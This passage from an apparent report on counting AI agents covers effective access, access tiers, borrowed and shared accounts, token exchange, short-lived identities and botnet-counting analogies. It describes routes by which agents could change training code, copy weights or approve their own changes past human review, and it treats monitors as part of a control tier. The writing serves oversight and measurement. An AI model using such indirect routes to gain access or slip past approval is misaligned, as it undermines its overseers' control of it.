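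The merge agent's route is an example of what security researchers call the *confused deputy* problem, in which one program gets another to use authority that the first does not have. Surapani and colleagues keep a graph of who delegated authority to whom. Such a graph might have no arrow from the merge agent to the pipeline's account, since nobody delegated that account's authority to the agent. A graph for counting effective access should include that arrow, because the agent decides what code the pipeline installs.

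Some powers require more than one permission. Sending out the model weights, for example, requires permission both to read them and to transmit them. Finding these powers means starting with everything an agent can do, adding whatever those abilities make possible in combination, and repeating until nothing new turns up. If two agents each hold half of such a combination, neither would count on its own, so the search also has to cover agents that work together.

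Even a careful graph will probably miss some effective access. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent's effective capabilities as the product of its tools and its reasoning ability, which makes the limits of its privileges harder to predict. Older automation got access to live systems because it did the same thing every time. A more capable model may find a route that isn't in the graph, as in the Hugging Face case, so a developer should treat the effective count as a minimum. The developer should also recheck the graph when upgrading a model, even if no permission has changed.

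### Standing access and access for one task

Access also differs in how long it lasts. *Standing access* stays in place until somebody removes it, whether or not the agent needs it for current work. *Task access* starts and ends with a particular job.

Suppose 300 agents have standing permission to merge code, and the developer instead gives each agent permission for ten minutes a day, when it has a change ready. If the changes are spread evenly over the day, a count at any given moment will include about two agents instead of 300. Whether that is a real improvement depends on who approves the requests. If a person reviews each one, most of the agents have lost the power to merge on their own. If software grants every request automatically, any of the 300 can still merge at any time without a person's approval.

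Developers may keep standing access for practical reasons. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) compares permissions that a user grants when installing software with permissions that the software requests as it runs, as phone apps do for location data. Granting permissions at installation suits agents badly because nobody knows in advance which resources a task will need, and an agent that requests them as it runs may need so many that people would constantly be answering requests.

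The effects of a permission can also continue after it ends. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delayed operation can outlast its approval. An agent with ten minutes' access to the cluster could start a training run that lasts two weeks, and for most of that time a snapshot would show no agent with access.

### What security clearances show

The US government has had a similar problem in counting people. By law it must report each year how many people hold a security clearance, which makes them eligible to see classified information. Early reports from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, gave a single total. ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* divided the total into people "in access" and people who were eligible but not in access.

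ODNI defines a person as "in access" if they have passed the investigation and been briefed into classified information. People who are eligible but not in access have also passed the investigation. They may hold sensitive jobs in which they could suddenly need classified information, but they can't see any until then. The latest government-wide figures are in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which was the last in the series according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*.

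| 1 October | In access | Eligible, not in access | Total | Share in access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,119,041 | 1,798,710 | 4,917,751 | 63% |
| 2013 | 3,091,977 | 2,058,402 | 5,150,379 | 60% |
| 2018 | 2,872,234 | 1,202,581 | 4,074,815 | 70% |
| 2019 | 2,949,756 | 1,294,181 | 4,243,937 | 70% |

Between 2012 and 2013 the total number of people with clearances rose by 232,628, while the number in access fell by 27,064. Anyone who saw only the total would have concluded that access to secrets was spreading. ODNI read the fall in access as a sign that agencies were reviewing their lists and withdrawing access from people who no longer needed it. Both figures fell the following year. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* reports that the number in access dropped by 164,000, about 5%, and that most of the reduction in the total was among people who had no access.

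For an agent, eligibility is like a role it could take up, and being in access is like a permission that is switched on. The reports count these two stages of granted access separately but don't measure whether the access is used. Under ODNI's definition, a person who was briefed years ago and has not opened a classified file since would still count as in access, although ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, describes people in access as actively using their clearance.

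The comparison with agents doesn't hold for the step from being eligible to being in access. Somebody has to brief each person into access, but an agent may be able to switch on a role by itself in well under a second. If so, knowing that an agent is "eligible but not in access" is little reassurance. A developer that publishes the two figures separately should also say whether a person decides when an agent moves from one group to the other.

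More recent clearance figures show how easily the meaning of such a series can change. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* still charts eligibility and access, but only for the Department of War (formerly Defense). ClearanceJobs put that department's figures in early fiscal 2026 at roughly 5.5 million eligible people, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million were in access. The eligible total is over a million higher than the last whole-government total, from 2019, even though it covers a single department and leaves out four of its intelligence agencies. This may be partly because the chart includes people who have left but remain eligible. Comparing the two totals would suggest a large increase in cleared people that may not have happened.

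The underlying records were also unreliable. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies. It found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete. Five of the agencies entered different numbers in two fields that should have matched. These were counts of people, who are much easier to tell apart than AI agents.

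### Tiers for when nearly every agent is privileged

One objection to counting effective access is that it would classify nearly every coding agent as privileged. Most code at an AI developer has some connection to training or oversight. Agents also write documents that other agents read, and some of their output may become training data. For a developer with 30,000 agents, the effective count could be close to 30,000, and people would learn no more from it than from the total number of agents.

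The objection is right about a single number.

A count of agents with privileged access can be limited to those that control something, leaving out those that only influence it. An agent that can change the code a pipeline installs controls what the pipeline does, whereas an agent that writes a report for a researcher only influences the researcher, who can disregard it. This limit misses some real risks, including planted instructions that another agent obeys, but counting every possible influence would include every agent.

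Even then the number will be large, so the developer needs to sort the agents into tiers. The most useful way to divide them is by whether a person has to approve the action.

| Tier | What the agent can do | In the three-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Change permissions, approval rules or oversight code, or decide what a monitor lets through, with no person's approval | Nobody, as long as a person approves edits to the permissions file |
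| Asset | Change training infrastructure or copy weights with no person's approval, directly or through other systems | Cluster agent and merge agent |
| Approval | Do any of these things, but only after a person approves the particular action | Permissions agent |
| None | None of these things, by any known route | Nobody |

Each agent counts once, in the highest tier it qualifies for. The control tier is at the top because an agent there can give itself or others any access in the lower tiers, and may be able to alter the records that the count relies on.

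Suppose a developer has 10,000 agents, of which 20 are in the control tier, 480 in the asset tier, 9,000 in the approval tier and 500 in none. The effective count is 9,500. One team then stops requiring review for merges to its training code, which moves 1,200 agents from the approval tier to the asset tier. The effective count is still 9,500, but the asset tier has grown from 480 to 1,680.

An agent's tier does not depend on how many steps its route takes, because a pipeline can go through five automatic steps in a few minutes, and at the end the merge agent has changed the cluster just as the cluster agent could. A longer route may still be safer because it gives a monitor more places to notice something, so the developer should keep the route on record.

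Agents that can copy weights need their own line in the count, because the damage from copying is permanent and a handful of these agents could go unnoticed among the 1,680 in the asset tier. AI monitors also need their own line. A developer that doubles its monitors will raise its control-tier count while quite possibly improving its oversight, and readers should be able to see that the added monitors caused the increase.

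The approval tier is the weak point because, as with Metric #14, formal permissions can differ from practice. Carlucci and colleagues question whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes, and Help Net Security notes that reviewers tend to accept the agent's explanation of its own work. A developer could test this by slipping changes with known, harmless faults into the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers reject. If they approve nearly all of them, the agents whose changes go through that queue belong in the tier they would occupy with no approval at all.

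## Agents that act under a person's or a shared account

A developer can sort its agents into tiers only after finding them in its records, and many agents are not listed there under their own names. An agent may use an engineer's login or share a service account with other programs, so a list of agent accounts will not include it.

### One change, three possible log entries

Suppose an engineer called Maria asks an agent to repair the program that starts training jobs, as described earlier. The entry in the repository's log depends on whose account the agent uses to push the change.

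If the agent runs on Maria's laptop and uses the repository key she has saved there, the server accepts the change as hers and logs it under her name. The log entry would look the same if she had made the change by hand.

The agent might instead run as an automated job on the developer's own machines. The job loads the secret for a service account called "svc-jobs", which 200 jobs share, and the log entry lists svc-jobs but not Maria. A reader can tell that a program made the change, but not which program, or whether it was an AI agent or an ordinary script. The job scheduler probably keeps its own log of job numbers and start times, and an investigator could try to match the two logs by time. With 200 jobs running at once, there will often be several candidates.

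In a third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and presents a credential that names both itself and Maria.

| Arrangement | User in the log | Agent in the log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's login | maria | None | Whether Maria or an agent made the change |
| Shared service account | svc-jobs | None | Which program made the change, and for whom |
| Agent's own identity, acting for Maria | maria | coding-agent/4 | Whether Maria knew about this particular change |

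*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from its user. The paper calls the result a black hole for accountability. It is also a problem for counting agents, because nobody can later tell their log entries from those of humans.

Borrowed logins also affect the tiers. Suppose a second engineer has to approve each change to the training code. If that engineer's agents work under the engineer's login, they may be able to approve changes themselves, and the log will record a human review. Unless approval requires something an agent cannot use, such as a physical security key that the engineer has to touch, these agents have approval-free access to the training code in practice.

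### Impersonation and delegation

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, defines a way to pass authority from a person to a program. It distinguishes two ways one party can act for another.

Under *impersonation*, the agent has all of Maria's rights within stated limits, and a system that receives the agent's token cannot distinguish the agent from Maria. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token states that the agent is acting for her. An organisation can deliberately allow impersonation, and can restrict it to certain actions, a short period or a single use.

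The exchange works as follows.

1. Maria signs in and receives a token that names her.
2. The agent's software sends this token to the issuing service as the "subject token" and states which system it wants to reach. It may also send an "actor token", which proves the agent's own identity.
3. The issuing service checks the tokens against its rules. Maria's token can include a field called "may_act", which names a party that may act for her.
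4. The service returns a new token for the system in question, often with narrower permissions than Maria's own.
5. The agent presents the new token to the repository, which uses the names in it for the access check and the log entry.

The second step largely determines what anyone can count later. If the software sends only Maria's token, the result can only be impersonation, not delegation. If it sends both tokens, the issuing service can return one that identifies both parties, but the standard lets the service decide whether to do so. A developer could therefore give every agent an identity and still have only people's names in its logs.

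Without its issue and expiry times, an impersonation token for Maria's repair might contain the following.

```
{
  "aud": "https://code.lab.example",
  "scope": "read write",
  "sub": "maria@lab.example"
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field identifies the system that should accept the token, "scope" lists the permissions, and "sub" (subject) identifies the user. A delegation token also has an "act" (actor) field.

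```
{
  "aud": "https://code.lab.example",
  "scope": "read write",
  "sub": "maria@lab.example",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent/4" }
}
```

An analyst can count the different names under "sub" in a month of impersonation tokens. This gives the number of people whose authority was used, which could be fifty whether they ran no agents or a thousand. A token can also include a "client_id" field that identifies the software that requested it. If only the agent platform uses a particular client ID, every token with that ID came from an agent, even though the subject is Maria. The issuing service's log may contain similar information. None of this helps if the agent picked up a key on Maria's laptop, since no exchange took place.

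Delegation tokens let an analyst count users, agents, and pairs of user and agent. The count of agents depends on how the issuing service names them. If Maria runs six copies of the coding agent, the analyst will count six agents when "act" gives each copy a number, as in the example, but only one when "act" contains only "coding-agent", and that one will also include the copies run by every other engineer in the company. South expects delegation to let logs record which agent instance performed an action, but that requires each instance to have its own name.

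The "act" field also doesn't prove that an AI agent was involved. Jones and colleagues illustrate it with a human administrator in one example and ordinary web services in another. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal for a standard, that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify types of actors. Until one exists, a developer that counts actors needs its own list of which names belong to AI agents, or its total will include every program that called another on a user's behalf.

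If Maria's agent starts a sub-agent to run the tests, the "act" fields can nest.

```
"sub": "maria@lab.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "test-agent/9",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent/4" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one now making the request, and the inner one came before it, so a single token identifies both agents and links them to Maria. However, under RFC 8693 the receiving system must ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. They are included only for information, and the receiving system has to trust that the issuing service recorded them correctly. An analyst can count the agents in this chain, but South asks that the last system be able to verify every step back to the user, which the format does not allow.

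South describes two other cases that the exchange handles badly. One is an agent that serves a whole team, for example in a chat channel where ten engineers give it instructions. The token can name only one subject, and no widely used protocol supports agents that several people share. The other is an agent that operates a browser by clicking and typing. It works inside a session that Maria has already opened, so it needs no token of its own, and South considers its actions nearly impossible to distinguish from hers.

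### Fifty engineers and one service account

Suppose fifty engineers each run six agent instances under their own logins, and another 200 instances run as jobs under a shared account, svc-jobs. All 500 instances can change the training code, and none has its own account.

| What the developer counts | Result now | Result if each engineer starts six more instances |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts registered to agents | 0 | 0 |
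| Service accounts that agents use | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts of any kind that agents use | 51 | 51 |
| Running agent instances | 500 | 800 |

An inventory of agent accounts would correctly show zero. The figure of 51 is more useful because it includes every account through which an agent can reach the training code, and anyone withdrawing the agents' access would need a list of those accounts. But it is a poor measure of exposure, because the number of agents could grow tenfold without changing it, and it would fall if an engineer resigned.

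Sharing an account also gives agents access they do not need. Suppose only ten of the 200 jobs ever have to restart a training run. The account needs that permission, so all 200 jobs have it, and a count of effective access has to include them all. If the developer moves the ten jobs to a separate account and removes the permission from svc-jobs, the number of jobs that can restart training falls from 200 to 10, while the number of accounts that agents use rises from 51 to 52. A developer that counted only accounts would therefore record a slight increase after removing most of the excess access.

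Agents that use engineers' logins also get those engineers' access. If eight of the fifty engineers can edit the monitor's code without review, so can their 48 agents, even if all 48 are meant to tidy up documentation.

US labour statistics separate these units more carefully. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment figures from a survey of employers, which counts jobs on payrolls, and a survey of households, which counts each working person once. A nurse who works for two hospitals adds two to the first figure and one to the second. The household survey also includes self-employed people and farm workers, whom the employer survey leaves out. To help readers compare the two, the Bureau publishes a version of the household figure adjusted to the employer survey's definitions.

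A count of logins includes Maria and her six agents only once, just as a count of employed people includes a nurse with several jobs only once. The difference matters much less for workers, because only about one in twenty employed Americans has more than one job, while the example has almost ten agents per account. An interviewer can also ask the nurse about a second job, but a login record often doesn't show how many agents used the login. A developer has to collect that information while the agents are running. It could then publish both the account count and the agent count and explain how they relate, as the Bureau does with its two figures.

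### How common borrowed accounts are

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results of an online survey from January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran the survey and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. One question was how an AI agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action.

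| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174%, so many respondents must have given more than one answer. They are also shares of respondents, not agents, so a company with 10,000 agents under their own identities and one old agent on a shared account could reasonably have chosen both answers. Baron's heading for these results, that most AI agents borrow an identity, therefore goes further than the data. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that borrowed and shared accounts are ordinary practice at a substantial minority of the organisations that responded. Even if the sample were random, each share would be uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction.

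Baron's summary gives 68% as the share of organisations that cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from humans'. In the detailed results, that figure covers everyone who did not say they could do so "very clearly", so it may include people who could do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

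The answers about permissions are more worrying. When asked what typically determines an agent's access, 23% of respondents said the permissions of the human who made the request, and only 18% said the agent's own permissions. About half (52%) said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. The 48 documentation agents that can edit the monitor have inherited access in this way.

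A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys (fixed secrets that work for whoever has them) for agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. Both figures include planned use, so neither measures how many organisations do this today.

Convenience is probably the main reason agents act under a person's or a shared account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, observes that people have quickly got into the habit of sharing their own credentials with agents. Many software developers prefer to work on their own machines, where an agent can start at once under the local user's account. NIST warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user with broad access and makes a central register of agents hard to maintain. A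 shared account also avoids much of the work of setting up and maintaining authentication, which 27% of respondents in Baron's survey put at four days or more for a typical agent.

These surveys cover organisations in general. AI developers may be quite different, because they have unusually strong reasons to protect their systems and many build their own agent platforms. They also run far more agents per engineer, so each personal or shared account can hide more of them. Anthropic's published figure for its most-used internal platform suggests that a developer can count agent instances on a platform it controls, whatever accounts the agents use.

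### Separate identities for agents

The usual remedy is to give agents their own identities. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how organisations could do this with existing standards, including OAuth. Several of the project's aims would help with a count: access systems should be able to distinguish agents from humans, an agent should be linked to the specific user it acts for, and logs should connect each action to the non-human identity behind it. One possible test case is a pipeline in which agents develop and deploy software, which is close to what happens inside an AI developer.

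The concept paper was a request for comments and left many questions open. Booth and colleagues asked, for example, whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for one task. The answer can greatly change a count. The 300 agents on the engineers' laptops count as one if they share a fixed identity, but if each gets a new identity for every task, they count as 300 at first and as thousands by the end of the week.

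The paper drew more than 600 responses, which NIST used in the August post and in a set of design principles that followed in October. The August post concludes that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be accountable under an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. Its actions should be logged in a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

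Companies can already buy products that give agents their own identities. South names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta, and notes that the systems do not yet work together well. A developer that buys one must still decide how many identities to issue. Microsoft advises one identity per logical agent, so the developer in the example might have two, one for the coding agent and one for the agent that runs the jobs. South describes another model, in which an agent's identity derives from its user's. With one such identity for each engineer and one for the jobs, the total would be 51. Under the rules of Huang and colleagues, who give every copy its own ID, it would be 500. Any of these counts would be an improvement on zero, but two developers that had both adopted "separate agent identities" could still publish figures that differ by a factor of 250.

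Separate identities also make it easier to stop an agent. In Baron's survey, the most common ways to cut off an agent's access were disabling its identity and revoking its active session tokens, each cited by 49% of respondents. Disabling the identity locks Maria out if the agent uses her login, and stops 199 other jobs if it uses svc-jobs. People may hesitate to do either on suspicion alone. The problem would remain with Microsoft's two identities, since disabling the coding agent's identity would stop all 300 copies.

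### When the count jumps and nothing else changes

When the developer gives every instance its own identity, the number of agent accounts jumps from 0 to 500, although no agent gains any access. The same kind of jump occurred in the earlier example of 400 agents that shared one account. A competitor that leaves its agents on engineers' logins still reports zero. If regulators or journalists treat the figure as a score, the developer that improved its records looks worse than the one that did nothing, and both have a reason to keep agents on borrowed accounts.

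A developer can avoid this by labelling each session, meaning one connected period of work under an account. The label marks the session as driven by an AI agent and includes the agent instance's number. The agent platform assigns this number when it starts the instance and attaches it to every request the instance makes. The repository and the cluster copy the label into their logs, next to the account name. Counting the different instance numbers then gives 500 both before and after the agents get their own identities, because the label does not depend on the account.

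This method's weakness is that it relies on whatever starts an agent to label it. The 200 scheduled jobs are easy to label because the developer's own system starts them. The 300 agents under engineers' logins most need labels but are the hardest to label, because many run on laptops and the platform did not start them. Older systems may also drop the label because their logs have no field for it.

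Code repositories already have a rough version of such labels. Git, which most software teams use to record changes, takes the author's name for each change from settings on the machine where the change was made, so an agent on Maria's laptop normally records its work under her name. Some coding tools add a line to the change's description that credits the tool as co-author, and a developer can search for these lines to find agent-written changes under human accounts. The search gives a minimum, because an engineer can turn the line off or delete it. It also counts changes rather than agents, and one agent may make forty changes in a day.

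A label is more reliable if the issuing service adds it. The developer could remove saved keys from laptops and require every agent to obtain its tokens through an exchange, in which the issuing service fills in the "act" field with the instance's number. The label is then much like a separate identity, except in its permissions. An agent with a label but no permissions of its own can still do everything Maria can, so labelling improves the count without reducing access.

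This is a reason to introduce labels before separate identities. Suppose the developer starts labelling in January and counts 500 instances, then gives each instance its own account in March. If the label count in March is still 500, the number of accounts rose only because of the change in how they are assigned. If it is 900, the developer is also running 400 more instances than in January.

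## Short-lived agents and expiring tokens

The 500 labelled instances in that example are the agents running at one moment. Counting labels over a month would give a far higher number, because many agents run for only a few minutes and are then replaced. Counting tokens could give a higher number still, since one long-running agent may use hundreds.

### How a program gets a short-lived identity

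SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities they can prove, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Neither is specific to AI, but Otsuka and colleagues judge this family of standards to be the most mature option they reviewed for authenticating agents.

SPIRE has a central server and a small helper program on every machine. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it uses no AI. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that a program gets its identity in several steps.

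1. An administrator registers the identity on the server, for example `spiffe://lab.example/coding-agent`, with the conditions a process must meet to receive it. One condition might be the user account the process runs under.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it might present a document from the cloud provider, which the server checks with the provider. This step is *node attestation*.
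3. The server sends the helper the registrations for that machine. The helper obtains a signed identity document for each one and stores it.
4. A process starts and asks for its identity. The helper looks up the process in the operating system and compares what it finds with the registered conditions. This step is *workload attestation*.
5. If they match, the helper hands over the stored document.
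6. The helper replaces the document before it expires.

The process needs no password or saved key, so there is nothing like the repository key on Maria's laptop for an agent to pick up.

The two main forms of document are certificates, which work only with a secret key, and tokens, which work for whoever presents them. By default, a certificate lasts one hour and a token five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

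Security teams favour short lifetimes because a thief cannot use a stolen key after it expires. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes "short-lived" as typically an hour or less. Expiry also matters because credentials can be difficult to withdraw early. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, the specification for a newer kind of token that is tied to a key, defines no way to tell every system that a particular token is no longer valid. The drawback of short lifetimes is that programs depend on the identity service. If the service fails when a program's certificate has half an hour left, the program has half an hour before other systems start to refuse it.

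These documents are a poor guide to the number of agents. Each identity belongs to a registration, and under SPIFFE one workload may comprise many running instances. If 300 copies of a coding agent run under one registration on ten machines, the helper on each machine can give every copy there the same stored certificate, so ten certificates can serve 300 agents. The specification for the newer tokens explicitly allows this sharing and warns that it affects auditing. SPIRE can tell the copies apart only if the developer sets up registrations that separate them, although Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as distinguishing thousands of copies without enrolling each one. The records can also overcount agents, because the helper obtains documents in advance and some may be for programs that never run.

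### One agent, 720 tokens

An agent that runs for 30 days on hourly tokens uses 30 × 24 = 720 of them if its software replaces each token just as it expires. Software often renews earlier. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists half a certificate's lifetime as the default renewal point, so the same agent would use about 1,440 hourly certificates. On five-minute tokens with no early renewal, it would use 8,640. An operator who wants programs to survive a long server failure might choose 36-hour certificates and renew them every 12 hours, with 24 hours left on each, so the agent would use only 60.

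All of these figures describe one agent. If a security team takes the sensible precaution of cutting the token lifetime from an hour to fifteen minutes, the developer issues four times as many tokens to the same agents.

Counting only currently valid tokens avoids most of this problem for agents that run for weeks, but it fails for agents that run for minutes. If a sub-agent gets a one-hour token and finishes in six minutes, the token stays valid for another 54 minutes unless the platform cancels it. Leftover tokens are worth knowing about because somebody could steal one, but they shouldn't be counted as agents.

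### How many exist, how many start and how long they last

The number of agents that exist at a given moment may be very different from the number that start in a given period, depending on how long each one lasts. Similarly, a hospital may have far more or fewer patients tonight than it admitted this week, depending on how long patients stay.

*Little's law*, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects them:

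average number present = arrival rate × average lifetime

Suppose a developer's agents start 2,000 sub-agents an hour and each lasts six minutes (0.1 hours). On average, 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 sub-agents exist at any moment, and 48,000 start each day.

The law holds because the sub-agents' total running time in a day can be calculated in two ways. Multiplying the number of sub-agents by their average running time gives 48,000 × 0.1 = 4,800 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent instance running for one hour. Multiplying the average number present by 24 hours must give the same total, so the average number present is 4,800 ÷ 24 = 200.

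The law has conditions, but it doesn't require a particular pattern of starts or spread of lifetimes. Sub-agents may start at regular intervals or in clumps, and some may last seconds and others hours.

- The start rate and the average lifetime must settle down to steady values over the period. A developer that doubles its agents every month can still use the law for a single day if the agents last minutes, but not if they last months.
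- Agents must stop about as fast as they start. If they pile up, there is no stable average to calculate.
- All three quantities must cover the same agents. The formula will not work if the start log covers one platform and the count of running agents also includes laptops.

Over a limited period, the law is exact only if no agents are running at the start or the end. In the example, sub-agents that run across midnight can shift the day's total by at most 20 agent-hours in 4,800, which is negligible.

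The law also applies to tokens. If each sub-agent receives a token that lasts an hour, an average of 2,000 tokens are valid at any moment, or ten for every sub-agent still running.

### Four measures of the same sub-agents

A developer that reports once a quarter could give any of four measures: a *snapshot* of the agents running at one moment, the *peak* number running at once, the *cumulative total* of agents started, or the total agent-hours. The table compares these measures over a 90-day quarter. In the last column, the developer runs the same 48,000 sub-agents a day but starts them all between 2 and 3 a.m.

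| Measure | Starts spread over the day | All starts in one hour of the night |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at noon | About 200 | 0 |
| Peak | About 270 | About 5,000 |
| Cumulative total | 4,320,000 | 4,320,000 |
| Agent-hours | 432,000 | 432,000 |

(The peaks are rough, and assume that sub-agents start at random moments within the hours given.)

The agents do the same amount of work in both cases, but the noon snapshot misses all of it in the second. Even a snapshot at a random time would have less than a 5% chance of catching a burst, because each burst lasts only about 66 minutes, including the time the last sub-agents take to finish. A developer that took four random snapshots in a year would have about an 83% chance of missing the bursts every time.

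Snapshots of small groups are unreliable even without bursts. Suppose one sub-agent in a hundred has permission to merge code without review. About 20 of these start each hour, so on average two are running at any moment, although 480 hold the permission at some point in the day. If they start at random, about one snapshot in seven will show none. Quarterly counts of 3, 0, 2 and 4 might look like a trend even though nothing had changed.

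The cumulative total has a different weakness, because short-lived agents dominate it. If the first case also included 100 agents that ran for the whole quarter, they would make up a third of a typical snapshot but only about 0.002% of the cumulative total. The total also depends on how agents divide their work. If each six-minute task is split between two sub-agents that run for three minutes each, the total doubles even though the combined running time stays the same.

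Agent-hours would not change if the tasks were split like this, and bursts do not affect them. Dividing them by the 2,160 hours in the quarter gives the average number of agents present, so they are probably the best of the four measures for tracking the volume of agent activity. They are much less useful for judging the worst that could happen, because an agent that can copy model weights may need only a few minutes to do it. An hour of waiting for a test also counts the same as an hour of editing code, and a faster model can do more in each hour.

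### Group sizes in 2026

Developers published figures in 2026 that use several of these measures. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which is a ratio of agent-hours. It equals 24.8 agent-hours per person per workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Use varied widely between people. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000.

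OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, the top 1% of the company's daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. By Little's law, that means an average of at least 2.5 agents running at once over 24 hours, or 7.5 if all the work fell within eight hours.

A group of agents can also start far more sessions than it has members. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per agent. Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* describes a feature, released in May, that runs up to 16 sub-agents at once and up to 1,000 in a single run, so a count taken at any one moment would find at most 16. Willison (2026) describes a larger project, the coding-tool company Cursor's FastRender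 web browser, as the work of thousands of parallel agents.

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents is the number running at any one time in August, so it doesn't show how many started. If each agent lasted six minutes, about 300,000 started every hour. If each lasted eight hours, about 3,750 did. Another developer could publish a cumulative total a hundred times as high and still have fewer agents running at once.

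### How researchers counted infected computers

Security researchers faced a similar problem when measuring botnets, networks of computers that criminals infect with malicious software and control remotely. The estimated size of a botnet depends heavily on what researchers count.

Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, took control of the Torpig botnet for ten days. Infected machines looked for instructions at domain names they generated from the date. The researchers registered some of these names before the criminals did, so the machines reported to them.

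The malicious software on each machine calculated an identifier, normally from the hard disk's model and serial number, and sent it. This worked well for counting because the identifier stayed the same when the machine restarted or its internet address changed. Replacing the disk changed the identifier, but it also removed the infection.

In 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier disagreed about details such as the operating system, which suggested that different machines shared an identifier. Stone-Gross and colleagues therefore combined the identifier with those details, then removed 114 machines that appeared to belong to other researchers or curious outsiders.

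| What they counted over ten days | Result |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses | 1,247,642 |
| Disk identifiers | 180,835 |
| Identifiers combined with other details | 182,914 |
| Final estimate of infected machines | 182,800 |
| Average number of machines online at once | 48,532 |

There were almost seven times as many IP addresses as machines, because internet providers often give customers a new address when they reconnect. One machine had 694 addresses in ten days. Expiring tokens inflate a count of agents in the same way.

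Shared addresses had the opposite effect, because many homes and offices connect all their machines through one public address. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 infected machines behind 2,753 addresses. A shared service account similarly makes many agents look like one. The two errors don't reliably cancel out. For Torpig, the changing addresses had by far the larger effect, but an AI developer with long-lived shared accounts could easily undercount its agents.

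The size of the error also varied by country. Germany had 24,413 infected machines and the United States had 54,627, but Germany had about 326,000 addresses and the United States about 158,000, because German providers changed addresses more often. Counting addresses therefore made Germany appear to have twice as many infections. For the same reason, token counts could rank two AI developers in the wrong order by number of agents if their tokens had different lifetimes, even if both counted their tokens perfectly.

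Counting addresses worked well for estimating the number of machines over short periods. In a typical hour, the number of addresses was within about 1.3% of the number of machines, but over a day the two differed by 36.5%. The machines reported every twenty minutes, more often than most of their addresses changed.

For an agent that runs continuously and changes tokens at regular intervals, the inflation is easy to calculate:

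average tokens seen per agent = 1 + (length of counting period ÷ time between renewals)

If each agent's token is renewed every 30 minutes, counting tokens over one minute gives about 1.03 per agent, and counting over one day gives 49. But a very short count misses any agent that makes no request during that time, perhaps because it is waiting for a test. Counting instance numbers is better, if the platform assigns them.

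### Footprint and live population

Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, blamed much of the disagreement about botnet sizes on the lack of a clear definition. They distinguished a botnet's *footprint* (all the machines infected over its lifetime) from its *live population* (the machines connected at the same time). Among the botnets they tracked, footprints could exceed 100,000 machines, but live populations were normally a few thousand.

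After someone finds a flaw in a coding agent, investigators need the footprint, because any instance that ran in the past quarter may have left a bad change behind. Anyone who wants to know how many agents could act right now needs the live population.

Abu Rajab and colleagues also found that controllers sometimes ordered infected machines to open extra connections, called clones. Twenty botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 machines created 2,383,500 clones, or roughly 18 per machine. Counting clones as machines would have overstated the number of infected computers. Unlike a clone, a new AI sub-agent can make its own decisions and changes, so it belongs in a count of running instances even if it is a copy.

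Controllers also moved machines temporarily from one botnet to another, so adding the two botnets' footprints together could count the same machine twice. The same would happen if a developer moved an agent between two computing clusters and added up the clusters' monthly totals.

### When a restarted agent is the same agent

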